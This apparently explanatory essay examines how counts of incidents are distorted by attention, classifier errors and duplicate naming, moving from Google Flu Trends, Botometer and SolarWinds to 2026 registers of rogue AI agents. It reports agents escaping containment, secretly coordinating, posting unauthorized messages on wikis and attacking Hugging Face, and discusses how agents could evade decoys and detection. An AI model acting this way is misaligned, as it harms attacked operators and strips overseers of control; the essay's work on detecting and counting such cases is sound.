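### Public attention: Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how much influenza there was from people's Google searches. It was faster than the official American figures, which depend on reports from doctors. But *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure.

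People search for flu when they are ill, but also when it is widely covered in the news. Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's own changes to its search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms. Either change could have increased flu searches without any more people falling ill.

The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues combined them with slightly older official figures and regularly recalibrated the model. The result was better than either source alone. The official figures helped because news coverage affects doctors' patient counts less than it affects search counts.

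### A classifier's mistakes: the dispute over social bots

Around the same time, social scientists wanted to know how many of the accounts in political debates on Twitter were bots. Many used Botometer, a program that scores an account by how closely it resembles known bots. They typically chose a threshold and counted every account that scored above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested this practice in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. Over three months, they collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts from three sets of known bots and two of known people, in English and German. The scores separated bots from people imprecisely, and did worse in German. They also varied over time, so an account could cross even a cautious threshold while the same person was still running it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that most social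 science studies using the tool had unknowingly counted many people as bots and vice versa.

In *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial for social scientists, Botometer developers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer acknowledge that the tool can fail on accounts unlike those it was trained on. They advise researchers to check its scores by hand for some of the accounts in their own data, and to compare the full distribution of scores between groups instead of relying on one threshold.

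This advice works if a tool's errors are similar in both groups. If the tool gives too many German accounts high scores, comparing German with American accounts would still mislead. In a time series, the groups are the earlier and later periods, so the classifier must make the same mistakes throughout. Anyone who uses a classifier should therefore record its version and run a fixed set of known cases through it every quarter.

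### One intrusion under five names

In December 2020, security companies revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye called the hackers UNC2452, Microsoft called them Nobelium, and Volexity called them Dark Halo. CrowdStrike named the activity StellarParticle, and Palo Alto Networks named it SolarStorm. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods run by the nonprofit MITRE, lists all five names for the same campaign, but someone adding up the companies' reports could have counted five campaigns.

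The companies had some reason to keep separate names. Each saw mainly its own customers' networks, and treating two groups as one too early can mix up their methods and motives. Mandiant, which had been part of FireEye, waited until April 2022 to merge UNC2452 into APT29, its name for a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence.

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a table matching their names for hacking groups, and said they had already matched more than 80. Because the table leaves each company's own records unchanged, the companies can undo a mistaken match. A register of sightings could likewise link records that seem to describe the same event without deleting any of them.

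### The same faults in rogue-agent records

The number of websites known to host OpenAI's agents rose quickly in September 2026. On 4 September, the Nightingale researchers published their report on the German wiki. Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six sets of investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Kenneth DeGraff had found traces on at least 10 further sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18, and the Nightingale group had 23. The traces on Yoon's 18 sites dated from between May and July, so the September rise reflects more people looking for them.

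Dating each trace by when the agents left it, instead of when somebody found it, solves part of this problem. But people are more likely to notice an agent that posted on a wiki in November than one that posted in March, before anyone was searching. Old traces also disappear as moderators delete pages and servers discard logs. Both effects make recent months look busier than earlier ones, even if every date is right.

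Catalogues grow in a similar way. METR collected incidents for its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026 and has kept adding to the list as it finds new ones. The total of 44 can only rise, and how fast it rises depends partly on how hard METR looks.

News coverage affects the OECD's incident monitor even more directly. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models identify which groups describe an AI incident or hazard. A model then writes a summary from three of the articles, and another step compares it with existing entries to find duplicates. The monitor adds further articles for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

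OpenAI's agents stayed in the news for much longer than four days. The monitor's 31 July entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), includes the Hugging Face break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August, covers the same break-in, and OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026), from the end of August, repeats much of the story. In early September the monitor had two entries about the wiki and a third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), about both the wiki and the break-in. It then added OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026) after OpenAI's chief scientist spoke about the 700 agents that had joined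 the attack.

These seven entries mostly describe two episodes that had ended by the end of July. One entry falls in July, two in August and four in September, so anyone who counted each entry as a new incident would see the number double every month.

The monitor's dates can also be wrong. One OECD entry put the wiki episode in 2024 and another in 2023. *Incident 1668* (2026), in the human-edited AI Incident Database, gives 24 May 2026, the day the agents began posting. The OECD errors probably arose because Reuters' headline said "this spring", and a model that has to supply the year may draw one from its training data. The monitor writes the summary when it adds an entry, so later articles with the right year don't automatically correct it. On a chart of incidents by date, the two errors would make swarms of agents appear two and three years early.

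Human editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported. Yet it lists the agents' use of Vanderbilt University's link shortener separately from the wiki, and investigators attribute both to the same swarm. Separate entries are reasonable for counting victims, but a register of swarms should have one entry. Even victims are hard to count, because one Austrian, Helmut Leitner, hosts six of the affected wikis, which could be counted as one victim or six.

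Changes of method are also common. In November 2024 the OECD's monitor replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. It is now reclassifying its earlier entries with the new method, which is the right fix, but until it finishes, comparisons across that date mix two methods. The monitor's description of its output gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another, so the normal daily count is unclear. Li's study of Moltbook has a similar problem, because its two versions scored different accounts and posts.

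The series of scheming reports on X deals with several of these faults better than most. To remove duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts that described an event in similar words. They then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the wording was similar enough, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this may have missed some duplicates and merged some separate incidents. For example, if Claude deleted two people's files in the same month, the two incidents might be counted as one.

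Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tried to allow for changes in attention by counting posts that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction. These posts rose 1.3-fold while recorded incidents rose 4.9-fold, so general irritation with AI can't account for the increase. But if posting screenshots of scheming agents became fashionable, recorded incidents could rise without much change in general complaints about AI. The researchers accept that more attention to such behaviour may explain part of the rise.

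### Repairs, in working order

**A register can check its labels by auditing a random sample against operators' records.** Suppose it labels 120 sightings "undirected" in one quarter. Its keepers draw 40 at random and ask the likely operators for their logs. They get answers that settle 24 cases, of which 18 were undirected and 6 human-directed, so three-quarters of the settled cases had the right label. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 45% (18 of 40), if all 16 unanswered cases were human-directed, to 85% (34 of 40), if all were undirected. That means between 54 and 102 of the 120 sightings were undirected, before allowing for sampling error. The lower end is more likely, since criminals are less likely than companies to answer.

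The sample has to be random because cases where an operator comes forward are unusual. It should also include sightings labelled human-directed, or the audit will not find the undirected agents that analysts missed. The results can then supply the error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

An AI provider's records can overturn convincing evidence of AI use. In June 2024, a viral post on X seemed to expose a Russian troll by showing an error message suggesting that the account had run out of GPT-4o credits. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the message could not have come from the company's models, although the same account had used them to write earlier posts. People who believed the message were therefore mistaken, but so was anyone who concluded from the hoax that the account didn't use AI.

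Some records are available without an operator's help. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a public link to a chatbot conversation can't be doctored the way a screenshot can. An auditor could check incidents with such links first, provided no one treats the results as a random sample.

**A register should publish human-directed, undirected and undetermined counts side by side.** Readers can then see from the undetermined count how much the other two could change, which they can't do when a register publishes only confirmed cases. *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions* argues that extremely narrow definitions helped to keep China's official toll at six deaths in the two years from April 2020. China's strict controls also prevented infections, so it is hard to tell how much the definitions contributed. A register that accepted only agents whose operators had confessed would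 also be using too narrow a definition, and its trend would mainly reflect how willing companies were to confess.

**Keepers of the series should reclassify old cases when the rules change.** They should apply the old and new rules to at least one quarter's sightings and publish both results, much as Hubei reported clinically diagnosed cases separately. For older sightings, they need the original posts and logs, because a verdict alone isn't enough to apply a new rule. If that evidence is gone, they should end the old series at the rule change and start a new one.

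**A log of search effort** should record the hours people spent, the sites and phrases they searched, the tools they used, and the searches that found nothing, which volunteers have little reason to mention. Dividing sightings by hours corrects only roughly for effort, because people find the easiest traces first and tend to find fewer in later hours.

**Deduplication should preserve the original reports.** Each report needs its own number and a link to the incident it describes. The keepers can then count reports, incidents or agents from the same data, and separate two incidents that were merged by mistake. They should remove duplicates before drawing the audit sample, or an incident with hundreds of reports will fill most of it.

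The keepers of the series should run **fixed decoys**, such as bait servers or small old-fashioned wikis that accept edits as the German one did. The decoys' number, software and visibility should stay the same, so that a change in visits can't come from a change in search effort. They must also catch enough agents to be informative. If they caught three in one quarter and six in the next, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 25% of the time, given a total of nine and no real change. Old bait also stops working on newer models, so the keepers should run a replacement alongside it for several months before switching.

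An invented register that followed these rules might look like this:

| Quarter | Undirected | Human-directed | Undetermined | Hours of searching | Agents at fixed decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 140 | 48 | 400 | 21 |
| 2 | 15 | 180 | 55 | 500 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 430 | 330 | 2,000 | 22 |
| 4 | 44 | 460 | 296 | 2,000 | 41 |

Undirected sightings rose 2.7-fold in the third quarter, but volunteers searched four times as long and the decoys caught no more agents than before. The extra searching therefore probably caused the rise. In the fourth quarter, undirected sightings barely changed, while the decoys caught nearly twice as many agents. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. More agents were probably active, and the volunteers may have been missing them. The decoys can't show whether the extra visitors were undirected, because a criminal's agent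 would set them off too.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike bacteria, AI agents can read reports about themselves. Some agents in the Tencent fleet apparently read the volunteers' preliminary findings during the investigation. Operators also read such reports and can change an agent's instructions the same day. Future models may also learn from published descriptions of how investigators caught earlier ones.

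Germs sometimes evolve to escape a test. In 2006 Ripa and Nilsson described a strain of chlamydia in Sweden that lacked the piece of DNA some widely used tests looked for. They discovered it after recorded cases fell unexpectedly. The strain had an advantage because doctors didn't treat infections that the tests missed. Agents could come to evade detection in a similar way if operators keep the versions that nobody notices and replace the ones that get caught. But germs usually need many generations to change, and laboratories can fix a test by choosing another piece of DNA, whereas an agent can change its name, timing and writing style at once.

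Publishing the decoys' addresses would let outsiders check the figures, but it would also let operators tell their agents to avoid the decoys. One compromise is to publish the counts every quarter and release the addresses only after the decoys are retired, with an independent auditor checking the counts in the meantime.

The other difference is that no laboratory test can show whether a person directed an agent. In New Hampshire, investigators could test stored samples for the bacterium's DNA. Storing a wiki post doesn't help in the same way, because a post that someone ordered can be identical to one that nobody ordered. Operators' records are the closest equivalent to a bacterial culture, but an operator may have edited or deleted them.

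A sudden jump is also weaker evidence of error in agent counts than in disease counts. Whooping cough spreads from person to person, so a large outbreak among hospital staff with no cases among infants or in the surrounding town was a reason to doubt the test. Agents can multiply without spreading, because a company can start ten thousand of them on Monday and stop them on Friday. Removing that jump from the register as an outlier would delete a real event.
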